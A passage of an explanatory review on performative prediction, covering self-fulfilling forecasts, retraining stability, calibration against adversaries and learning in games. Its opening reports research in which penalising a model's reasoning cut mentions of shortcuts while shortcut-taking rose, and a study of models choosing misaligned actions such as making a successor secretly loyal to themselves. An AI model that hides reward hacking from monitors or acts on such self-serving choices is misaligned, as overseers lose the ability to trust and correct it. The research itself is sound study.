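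The penalty worked much like the lender's cut-off. Training could change the wording more easily than the behaviour, just as applicants could raise their scores more easily than they could become more reliable borrowers. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever scores better.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, Google found that the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened in that run too. Google analysed one small run that was not used in any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

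### Training on predictions about AI

Language models learn from text that includes predictions that AI systems will deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text how an AI behaves might behave that way itself. The prediction would then be self-fulfilling, even though its author never tested or monitored anything.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds. The last two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that imitated news articles,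 research papers, science fiction and other kinds of writing. The documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

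| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad predictions fulfil themselves is mixed. Adding them raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the questions they matched and had no effect on the rest. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise might mean only that the answers became less consistent. The filtered model is stronger evidence, because removing the discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices on both sets of questions. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many warnings about AI that adding more makes little difference.

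The effect of good examples is much larger and harder to dismiss. It carried over to the questions without matching documents, and random answers can't produce a rate of 6%. But a model that chooses the better of two written options may still behave badly over a long task, and one that has read millions of stories about well-behaved AI may have learned only which option sounds like them. The study's error bars also reflect only differences between eight wordings of the prompt, not how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same model again.

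Models get further training in being helpful and safe before release, which could erase these differences, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. They also report that other ways of adding the bad examples caused a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour, so the result depends on how and when a model is trained on the text.

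These results give researchers little reason to stop publishing warnings about AI. The bad examples made up 5 billion of the 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main stage of training, far more than one author could write, and still had a small and inconsistent effect. A developer worried about such text can add good examples instead of removing the bad ones. Adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, and the good examples lowered average performance on seven standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

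## Can a model be retrained until it fits the behaviour it causes?

Companies that run spam filters, credit scores or video recommendations usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining. They collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to those data, deploy it and repeat. But each new model can change people's behaviour again, so the process may never settle. The 1954 theorem proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that repeated correction will reach it.

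Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of performative prediction with a paper that found conditions under which retraining settles. They describe a model by its parameters θ. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that appear when a company deploys model θ. For a lender, these are the finances and repayments of its applicants once it scores them with θ. The distribution map extends the idea of the response function R from a single outcome to a whole population.

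A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one case z, for instance by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. A company can check stability by refitting the model on data it already has and seeing whether the model changes. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models the company could choose. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to certify, because the company would have to know how well every other model would do on the data that model would produce.

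### When retraining settles

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is its forecast of an average, and publishing θ makes the true average 10 + εθ. With squared loss, the best-fitting θ is the average of the data, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ.

| ε | Forecasts, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 | Approaches 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Oscillates towards 6.67 |
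| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5 | Grows without limit |

The stable forecast is 10/(1 − ε), which is −20 when ε is 1.5. So a stable model exists, but retraining moves the forecast away from −20 unless it starts exactly there.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. This difference is the smallest average distance that cases in one dataset would have to move to match the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, so a large γ means that one model clearly fits the data best. β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit. In the example γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if the absolute value of ε is below 1.

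The proof compares the results of retraining two models that are a distance d apart. Deploying them produces data that differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data. That slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit, so the best fits to the two sets of data are at most βεd/γ apart. If ε < γ/β, this is less than d. Each retraining step is then at most εβ/γ times as long as the one before, and the models converge to one that retraining leaves unchanged. There can't be two such models, because retraining would bring them closer together and so change at least one of them.

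Convergence can still be slow. If εβ/γ is 0.5, four rounds remove more than 90% of the distance to the stable model, but if it is 0.95, this can take 45 rounds. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which studies how to set reliable error margins for a settled model's forecasts, also notes this slowdown.

The curvature condition matters even if people barely react. If the loss is a straight line, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the permitted range to the other. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however small ε is. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes it by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions rather than to its parameters.

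### Stable models that forecast badly

Suppose the residents of a street read a forecast of whether their summer party will go ahead. If the forecast is 100%, everyone prepares and the party is certain to happen. If it is 50%, people prepare half-heartedly and the party happens half the time. Both forecasts are self-consistent and stable, but the 50% forecast always misses by half, a squared error of 0.25, while the 100% forecast has an error of 0. A forecaster who starts at 50% will never find the better forecast by retraining, because the party will keep happening half the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

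Retraining can even make a good forecast worse. In an example from Perdomo, an event's probability ends up one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who publishes 100% is nearly right, since the event happens 99% of the time and the average squared error is 0.01. Retraining changes the forecast to 99%, then 98%, and so on until, after 50 rounds, it starts alternating between 50% and 51%. Each round corrects an error of one point, but the average squared error rises to 0.25, about the worst possible in this example.

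Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for a sharply curved loss, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when the forecast has little influence. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, an event's probability is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches how often the event then happens. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though the event then happens only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes the event slightly more certain and so easier to forecast, which lowers the average squared error from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

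### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a new model's performative risk is its loss on the current data plus the change in that loss when deployment changes the data. A company can therefore reduce its performative risk by learning, which means fitting the population as it currently behaves, or by steering, which means changing that behaviour into something easier to predict.

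In the party example, suppose the forecaster considers replacing 50% with 100%. On the current data, a forecast of 100% would be completely wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. The error for 50% is only 0.25, so learning alone would not lead the forecaster to switch. But publishing 100% would change the residents' behaviour and reduce the error of that forecast from 0.5 to 0.

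Steering towards accuracy isn't necessarily good for the people involved. In the bank run, forecasts of 0% and 100% withdrawals are both perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't favour the 0% forecast, which saves the bank. A lender could also make its default forecasts more accurate by charging risky borrowers so much interest that they are sure to default. Avoiding this requires a loss function that includes what happens to people as well as the prediction error.

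How much a company can gain by steering participants' behaviour depends on its performative power, which Hardt and colleagues defined in 2022. It is the most that any single action by the company, such as changing its ranking algorithm, could change the average participant's behaviour. A company with no performative power can only learn to predict behaviour, much as a small farm has to accept the market price of wheat. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two companies offering identical services have none.

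Researchers have estimated a lower bound for Google's power over traffic to a competing shopping site. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange search results. Consistently moving the top result down reduced its clicks by up to 66%. For the estimate, the researchers assumed that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, that the site is in the top two results for 70% of those visits, and that moving it down has an effect a fifth smaller than for the top result. Multiplying these figures (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66) gives about 30% of the traffic.

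Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this estimate conservative, but only the effect on clicks comes from the experiment. The 80% is close to a figure from the European Commission's case against Google, in which up to 82% of traffic to such sites came through Google in 2012. The 70% is an assumption, and if the site were in the top two for only 35% of visits, the estimate would be about 15%.

### Sudden jumps, memory and competing models

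The original theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The beach example breaks this assumption because the beach fills if the forecast crowd is below half the town and stays empty otherwise. Retraining on only the latest day's data makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100%.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the assumption by having the company retrain on all its past data and pick one of its past models at random for each forecast. They proved that this mixture of models becomes nearly stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. At the beach, averaging all past days gives forecasts of 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, which approach 50%.

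The beach is still completely full or empty every day, so these forecasts remain wrong by about half the town. The guarantee also requires a limit on how large errors can be, which rules out unlimited growth. In the earlier example with ε = 1.5, suppose the company never allows a forecast above 100. Retraining raises the forecast to 100, where it stays, while the true average is 160. That model is stable only because it is the best one the company permits.

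In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found that reusing old data also makes retraining converge faster and on a wider range of problems. Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that, when feedback is too strong for the original theorem to apply, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

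Wisconsin's dropout warnings have been cited as a real case of a sudden jump, but the estimated jump at the cut-off was so uncertain that there may have been no jump.

In the original framework, people also react to each model as if it were the first. In reality, drivers who have followed a bad traffic forecast may ignore the next one. Memory can sometimes help retraining settle. If ε is −1.5, retraining produces ever wider swings (0, 10, −5, 17.5). If people respond to the average of the last two forecasts instead, the swings shrink and the forecast settles at 4. Farina and Perdomo's result also covers data that depend on the whole history of models.

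Competing models are a more serious complication. Suppose two companies publish forecasts a and b of the same average, and the forecasts cause that average to be 10 + 0.75a + 0.75b. If only one company retrained, its forecasts would settle, because 0.75 is below 1. But if both start at 0 and retrain together, each new forecast is 10 plus 1.5 times the last, so the forecasts grow without limit. A company that measured only its own influence would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

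Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to this case, again assuming that errors are limited. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives statistical methods for estimating the stable models of one or several companies, but relies on sensitivity conditions like those in the original theorem.

### Very strong feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same kind of linear feedback as the earlier example, but allows it to be strong. The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the 10 in 10 + εθ. On a video platform, the signal might represent a video's quality, while εθ is the extra viewing from the platform's promotion.

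Hardt shows that a penalty δ on large forecasts can make retraining converge. Each round now replaces θ with (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ). If ε = 1.5 and δ = 1, the forecasts are 0, 5, 8.75 and 11.6, and they approach 20 instead of growing forever. A forecast of 20 makes the true average 40, twice the forecast. The forecasts are still useful for ranking, because a video with a stable signal of 20 instead of 10 ends up with a forecast of 40 and is placed first.

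This holds if promotion affects every video equally. Suppose a third video has a stable signal of 12 but responds less to promotion, with ε = 1. Its forecast settles at 12, below the 20 for the video with a signal of 10. Hardt's general formulas cover such differences and imply that a platform can end up favouring videos that respond well to promotion over better ones.

With linear feedback, a company can calculate the stable forecast from its first three forecasts and publish it without waiting for retraining to converge. If the first three are 0, 10 and 15, the second change is half the first, so ε is 0.5 and the stable forecast is 20. This works only if nothing else changes. If the stable signal drifts from 10 to 12 before the second retraining, the third forecast is 17, so the company estimates ε as 0.7 and calculates a stable forecast of 33 instead of the correct 24.

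Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If each new training set is 10% human text and 90% output from the previous model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round, and about 22 rounds remove 90% of it. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the gap shrinks far more slowly, and the total number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold each time the gap halves. These results assume that a model reproduces its training data perfectly. Real models learn from limited samples and can lose rare material, one of the main worries about training on generated text.

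### How much of this has been tested?

Most of the evidence is mathematical or simulated, and Kehrenberg and colleagues report that few real-world experiments exist. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a lender using real records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten recorded traits, such as how many credit lines they had open, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed these traits a little, but diverged when they changed them a lot.

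Retraining that adjusts the model one small step at a time also settled when reactions were weak, even though none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for that method. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary in some cases. But the researchers invented the rule for how applicants reacted, so the simulation can't show how sensitive real borrowers are or whether a real lender's retraining would settle.

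Neither of the studies of deployed systems followed a model through repeated retraining. The browser experiment measured how much the order of search results affects clicks, and the Wisconsin study tested whether risk labels affected graduation. To test the theorem directly, a company would have to record the model, the predictions and the outcomes over many rounds of retraining, and vary the model enough to separate its effects from changes that would have happened anyway.

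*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an experiment that would show before deployment whether predictions change yes-or-no outcomes, but it also identifies settings where the experiment would need too many cases to be practical. Testing the model on a small group can also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation company that first tries a new model on selected users in San Francisco. If only a few drivers have the model, their choices barely affect traffic, so its forecasts may look accurate until everyone starts using it. The paper derives limits on how far a model's performance on such a sample can differ from its performance on the whole population, and illustrates them with data from Germany's public employment service.

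## How well can a forecaster do against an opponent that learns?

When retraining settles on a stable model, it is because people react to each model in much the same way every time. An opponent who studies the forecaster can change his own reactions. Statisticians usually illustrate the worst case with someone who wants to embarrass the forecaster and decides each day whether it will rain.

### The rainmaker

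Each morning the forecaster announces a chance of rain. The rainmaker then makes it rain if she said less than 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. For example, it rains every time she says 30%. Each number she announces is therefore at least 50 percentage points away from the share of days on which it rains when she announces it.

Hiding the forecast doesn't help if the forecaster's method is deterministic, meaning that the same past always leads to the same forecast. A rainmaker who knows the method can work out today's forecast himself, just as Scriven's contrary person works out a secret prediction.

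The problem came up in a debate about Bayesian forecasters, who start with a set of beliefs (a prior) and update them by the rules of probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a forecaster must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. If it then rains on only 40% of her 70% days, she can't adjust her later forecasts to compensate without contradicting her prior. Dawid wondered whether some prior might be calibrated whatever the weather. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none is. In his proof the weather is random, but the chance of rain depends on the forecast by a rule that never makes the two equal.

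Any such rule must change the chance of rain abruptly at some forecast. If the chance changed continuously with the forecast, then by the 1954 theorem some forecast would match the chance of rain it produced, and the forecaster could repeat it every day. The rainmaker wins because he switches from certain rain to certain sunshine at a forecast of 50%.

### Two players who study each other

Most opponents want to win something, rather than only spoil a forecast, and they forecast each other in order to win it. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game indefinitely, each choosing the best reply to what they believe about the other. They assumed that these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. Under these conditions,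 both players learn to predict accurately, and their play becomes a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other.

A small initial probability on the opponent's true strategy is enough because evidence accumulates fast. Suppose a player gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that her opponent always plays heads, and otherwise expects him to toss a fair coin. After ten heads in a row, she puts the chance that he always plays heads at about 51%, and after twenty at 99.9%. If she had started at zero, her estimate would have stayed there no matter how many heads she saw.

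John Nachbar objected in 1997 that two learners will often start by giving zero probability to each other's actual strategies. Foster and Young (2001) illustrate the objection in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* with the game of matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match and loses a dollar to B if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal chances. Neither can predict the other's next penny, but both can predict the probabilities, which is the best any forecaster could do.

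Now suppose that each player assumes the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias, and estimates the bias from past play. If B has played heads in 6 of the first 10 rounds, A puts the chance of another heads at about 58%. A wants a match, so A plays heads with certainty. B reasons about A in the same way and also chooses one side with certainty. Neither player is tossing a coin, as the other assumes, so neither player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

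### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young showed that in some games no beliefs solve this problem, however the players learn and however far ahead they plan.

In a slightly modified game of matching pennies, every payoff shifts by a small random amount before the first round and then stays fixed. Each player sees only their own payoffs. For example, the players might win ice cream, milk shakes, cola and crisps instead of money, with neither knowing how much the other likes each prize.

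Suppose both players predict each other well. Their choices can't both be certain. If A were sure to play heads, B would foresee it and play tails, but then A would foresee that and play tails too. So at least one of them, say A, must randomise, and a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to that player.

For example, suppose A gains $1.02 from matching on heads and $1 from matching on tails, and loses $1 otherwise. If A thinks B will play heads with probability q, then the expected payoff in dollars is 2.02q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The two are equal only if q is 200/402, or about 49.75%. If A's forecast is 49.8%, A plays heads for certain, because its expected payoff is about a fifth of a cent higher than that of tails.

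A's forecast can depend only on A's starting beliefs and both players' past moves. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and so at most that many possible forecasts. But A's payoffs come from a continuous range, so the chance that they make A exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true of B, so neither player randomises, and at least one of them is predicting badly.

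That argument covers players who think only about the next round. The full proof also has to rule out the possibility that patient players settle into a long, predictable pattern of choices made without randomising. If both players predicted well, neither could expect to win more than a small amount, because in this game one player's gains are almost exactly the other's losses. A player who strongly favoured one choice would let the other profit easily. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, and the chance that their payoffs leave them indifferent for that long is again zero.

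For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. According to Foster and Young's published abstract, the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong in "a positive fraction" of rounds. An outsider can do better than either player, because the overall share of heads may still settle near its equilibrium value.

The theorem applies most directly to games like this one, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium involves randomising. For other games, Foster and Young prove only that the failure has some chance of happening, which could be tiny. The theorem also assumes that players are perfectly rational. A player who tossed a coin whenever two choices were nearly equal would occasionally give up a fifth of a cent and be much easier to predict.

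### Players who can consult an oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a set of beliefs that contains a grain of truth about players who hold those same beliefs. Its players can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the oracle too. Ismael's contrary lamp shows why this is difficult. If a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 and then does the opposite of the answer, any definite answer is wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering such questions at random, so that the program prints 1 half the time.

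*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why Foster and Young's proof does not apply to these players. The oracle's answers can shift the players' beliefs until heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. The players can then randomise, as the equilibrium requires.

Bayesian players with consistent beliefs may play badly for ever if they don't know their environment. They approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts as though it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that ordinary Bayesian players converge to near-equilibrium play in repeated games whose rules they know. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

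These results are about what is possible in principle. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the right answer through a series of guesses, but can never confirm that it has reached it. The 2016 paper describes its solution as purely theoretical, though it suggests that practical methods could follow. Like the 1954 theorem, it proves that consistent forecasts exist but doesn't show how two real programs with limited time would find them.

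### Randomising the forecast

The forecaster in the rain story has a much simpler defence, which is to randomise her forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who does this can achieve calibration whatever the weather. The rainmaker may know her method and her whole record, but he has to choose today's weather without seeing the random draw that determines today's forecast.

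*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple way to stay calibrated against an opponent that learns. The forecaster records a gap for each forecast she has used, which is the number of rainy days minus the number that the forecast implied. Suppose it rained on 52 of the 100 days when she said 49%, a gap of +3, and on 50 of the 100 days when she said 51%, a gap of −1. Today she says 49% with probability 1/4 and 51% with probability 3/4, so that the gaps weighted by these probabilities cancel (1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0).

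If it rains, saying 49% widens the gap at 49%, and saying 51% narrows the gap at 51%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. When each effect is weighted by the chance of that forecast, the two nearly cancel, so the rainmaker's choice makes almost no difference to the forecaster's expected record. The remainder depends on the distance between the two forecasts. With a forecast available at every whole percentage point, a refined version of the method limits the average calibration error to half a percentage point in the long run.

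Reaching that limit takes time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error of such randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days, and that in general no method can guarantee a faster rate. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many days.

The method involves no meteorology at all. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting", because it only arranges for today's error to offset earlier ones.

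### When the forecast leaks

If the rainmaker sees which forecast was drawn before he acts, he can make it rain whenever the forecast is 49% and keep the day dry whenever it is 51%. Each forecast is then wrong by 51 percentage points, so randomising does not help. When a forecast is public, the opponent can usually see the draw.

In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) respond by changing the standard. Ordinary calibration judges a 29.99% forecast and a 30.01% forecast separately. Suppose it rains on 80 of the 100 days with the first forecast and on 10 of the 200 days with the second. Each forecast is far off separately, but together they give 90 rainy days out of 300, which is exactly 30%. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts in this way, giving them less weight the further apart they are. For instance, if the weight falls linearly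 to zero at a distance of one percentage point, two forecasts 0.02 points apart count 98% towards each other's average.

The forecaster can now respond to the rainmaker who switches at 50% by forecasting 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The weather then alternates between dry and wet, so half the days are rainy, and all her forecasts are close to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic method achieves smooth calibration against every rainmaker, including one who sees each forecast before he acts. The method needs data from only a fixed number of recent days.

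A forecaster who gives up ordinary calibration also gives up a protection for the people who use her forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if forecasts are calibrated, anyone who acts on them as if they were true probabilities will have no regret in the long run. Over all the days with a given forecast, they could not have done noticeably better by choosing some other action on those days. This holds for every user at once, as long as everyone's stakes are limited.

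Smooth calibration guarantees less. Suppose a commuter carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and it is always dry when the forecast is 50.01% and always rains when it is 49.99%. She will be wrong on all of those days. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart argue that users have good reasons to change their behaviour gradually near a cut-off, and that such users lose almost nothing from smoothing. A commuter who takes the umbrella half the time when the forecast is near 50% will be right about half the time. But many institutions use sharp cut-offs, like the one for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, and for them the guarantee is weak near the cut-off, where they most need it.

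If people's response function R is continuous and doesn't change, smooth calibration forces most forecasts to be close to self-consistent ones. For the candidate who attracts sympathy votes, where R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, a smoothly calibrated forecaster would eventually publish about 50% most of the time without estimating R. This forecaster, unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's, doesn't have to know R in advance, but does need many repetitions of the same situation. The method can require a lot of computation because it has to be able to find a fixed point of any continuous function.

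The same idea avoids the obstacle in Foster and Young's theorem. Suppose all the players in a game use the same deterministic, smoothly calibrated procedure, so they share one forecast of everyone's behaviour. Each then plays an approximate best reply that changes gradually with the forecast. In matching pennies, player A would shift gradually from mostly tails to mostly heads as the forecast passed 49.75%, instead of switching all at once. Foster and Hart prove that play is then close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly every round, even though each player knows only their own payoffs.

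This requires the players to accept slightly less than the best available payoff, and to either agree in advance on a forecasting procedure or let a central office publish the forecast. The proof fails if each player forecasts separately. With ordinary calibrated forecasts made separately, only the long-run averages settle, into a looser pattern called a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be linked as if by a shared signal such as a traffic light. Enemies are unlikely to use a common forecast, though firms or drivers might well do so.

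### Forecasts that pass a list of tests

In 2025 Perdomo used this line of work to answer Morgenstern's question about public forecasts. In Perdomo's setting, each person has features x, such as age or test scores, that the forecast cannot change. The forecaster publishes a forecast p. The outcome y, which lies between 0 and 1, may then depend on x and p in any way, and the forecaster doesn't know how.

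A test is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes it if

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε

where ε is the error allowed. A forecaster who passes every test on a chosen list is performatively multicalibrated. If the only test is c = 1, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, which is what the authors of the 1954 proofs asked for. If c is 1 for pupils at rural schools and 0 for everyone else, the forecasts also have to be right on average for rural pupils. A test can depend on the forecast too, for example by giving more weight to high forecasts.

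Perdomo reduces the task to one that other researchers had already solved. An online algorithm makes forecasts one at a time and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Several such algorithms guarantee that, on every test, the errors c × (y − p) add up to at most Regret(n) after n rounds, where Regret(n) grows more slowly than n. This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, so it also holds when people react to forecasts.

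The forecaster therefore runs the algorithm on n people, publishing each forecast and recording what happens. She keeps all n forecasting rules that the algorithm used along the way, and for each later person she picks one of them at random. Farina and Perdomo later used the same device for retraining. With probability at least 1 − δ, her error on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

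where |C| is the number of tests. The first term is the algorithm's average error during the run. The second allows for luck in which people and outcomes the run happened to include.

For an algorithm called K29, the first term is √(|C|/n). With 100 tests and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.21 after 10,000 people and 0.021 after a million. Even the smaller bound allows large errors in small groups. If a tenth of pupils are rural, an error of 0.021 on the rural test could mean that forecasts for rural pupils are off by 21 percentage points on average. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

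K29 resembles the method with the rain gaps. For each forecast p it might make, it adds up its past errors, giving the most weight to those for similar people who received similar forecasts. A positive total means that outcomes have tended to exceed forecasts. If the total is positive even at 100%, K29 forecasts 100%. If it is negative even at 0%, K29 forecasts 0%. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the total is zero. Such a forecast is certain to exist only if the total changes continuously with p, so K29 requires tests that are continuous in p.

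The 1954 theorem required people's responses to be continuous, but this result requires only that the tests be continuous. The beach fills when the forecast is below half the town and empties otherwise. A forecaster who mixes forecasts just below and just above 50% can still pass any continuous test, because such a test gives the two nearly equal weight. The same forecaster would fail a test that counted only the forecasts below 50%, because the beach would be full on every day with such a forecast.

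The bound also assumes that later people come from the same population as the first n and respond to forecasts in the same way. The online algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who keeps changing tactics, but the forecaster loses that protection once she stops the algorithm and draws from the stored rules. Against a spammer or a rival trader, she would have to keep the algorithm running.

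### Calibration without skill

Perdomo's second theorem shows a limitation of the first. It uses the event for which retraining turned a nearly perfect forecast of 100% into one of about 50%. Suppose a forecaster chooses at random, with equal chances, between 50% and a number just above it. The event's probability is one percentage point higher than the first number if she forecasts that, and one point lower than the second if she forecasts that. She can therefore come as close as she likes to passing every bounded continuous test by choosing two numbers that are close enough together. But the event happens about half the time whichever number she draws, so her average squared error is about 0.25. This equals the variance of the outcome, so her forecasts explain none of the variation.

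Because her forecasts are performatively stable, the data they produce give her no reason to change them. The theorem shows that this can happen, but doesn't show that it usually does. It can happen only if some other forecast would make the system more predictable, which isn't true of many systems.

The weakness exists even when nobody reacts to forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every odd day and never on even days. The table compares three ways of forecasting its weather. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast. The refinement part measures how mixed rainy and dry days are among days with the same forecast.

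| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is badly calibrated, but she has found the pattern in the weather, and her error is a quarter that of the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Her miscalibration is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each of her forecasts with the share of rainy days among earlier days when she gave the same forecast removes the error due to miscalibration in the long run, while keeping the benefit of how she sorted the days. They call this "calibeating", and it works for any sequence of weather. In a reactive system, however, it guarantees only that the new forecasts beat the old ones on the outcomes that the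 new ones produced, and the old forecasts might have led to different outcomes.

A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise. By June 2019 the website FiveThirtyEight had made about 108,000 forecasts of roughly 10%, and those events had happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart argue that calibration on yes-or-no questions is easy enough to achieve that nobody should be surprised to see it often. They don't suggest that forecasters like FiveThirtyEight hedge deliberately.

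Calibration is still useful because it lets people use a forecast without studying the forecaster's habits. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its badly calibrated sales forecasts suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and well-calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

Whether an error of 0.25 is good depends on the opponent. Where rain falls every other day, it is very poor, because the pattern is easy to predict. Against the rainmaker, it is the best that any forecaster can guarantee. The forecaster can keep her error to 0.25 by always forecasting at or very near 50%, and the rainmaker can keep it from falling below 0.25 by tossing a fair coin each morning to decide the weather.

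## How should a forecast that can change its outcome be scored and published?

When nobody reacts to a forecast, the Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. If she believes an event has a 60% chance and says so, her expected squared error is 0.24. If she says 70%, it is 0.25, and any other forecast besides 60% also raises it above 0.24. A score that rewards forecasters most for stating the probability they believe is called a proper scoring rule.

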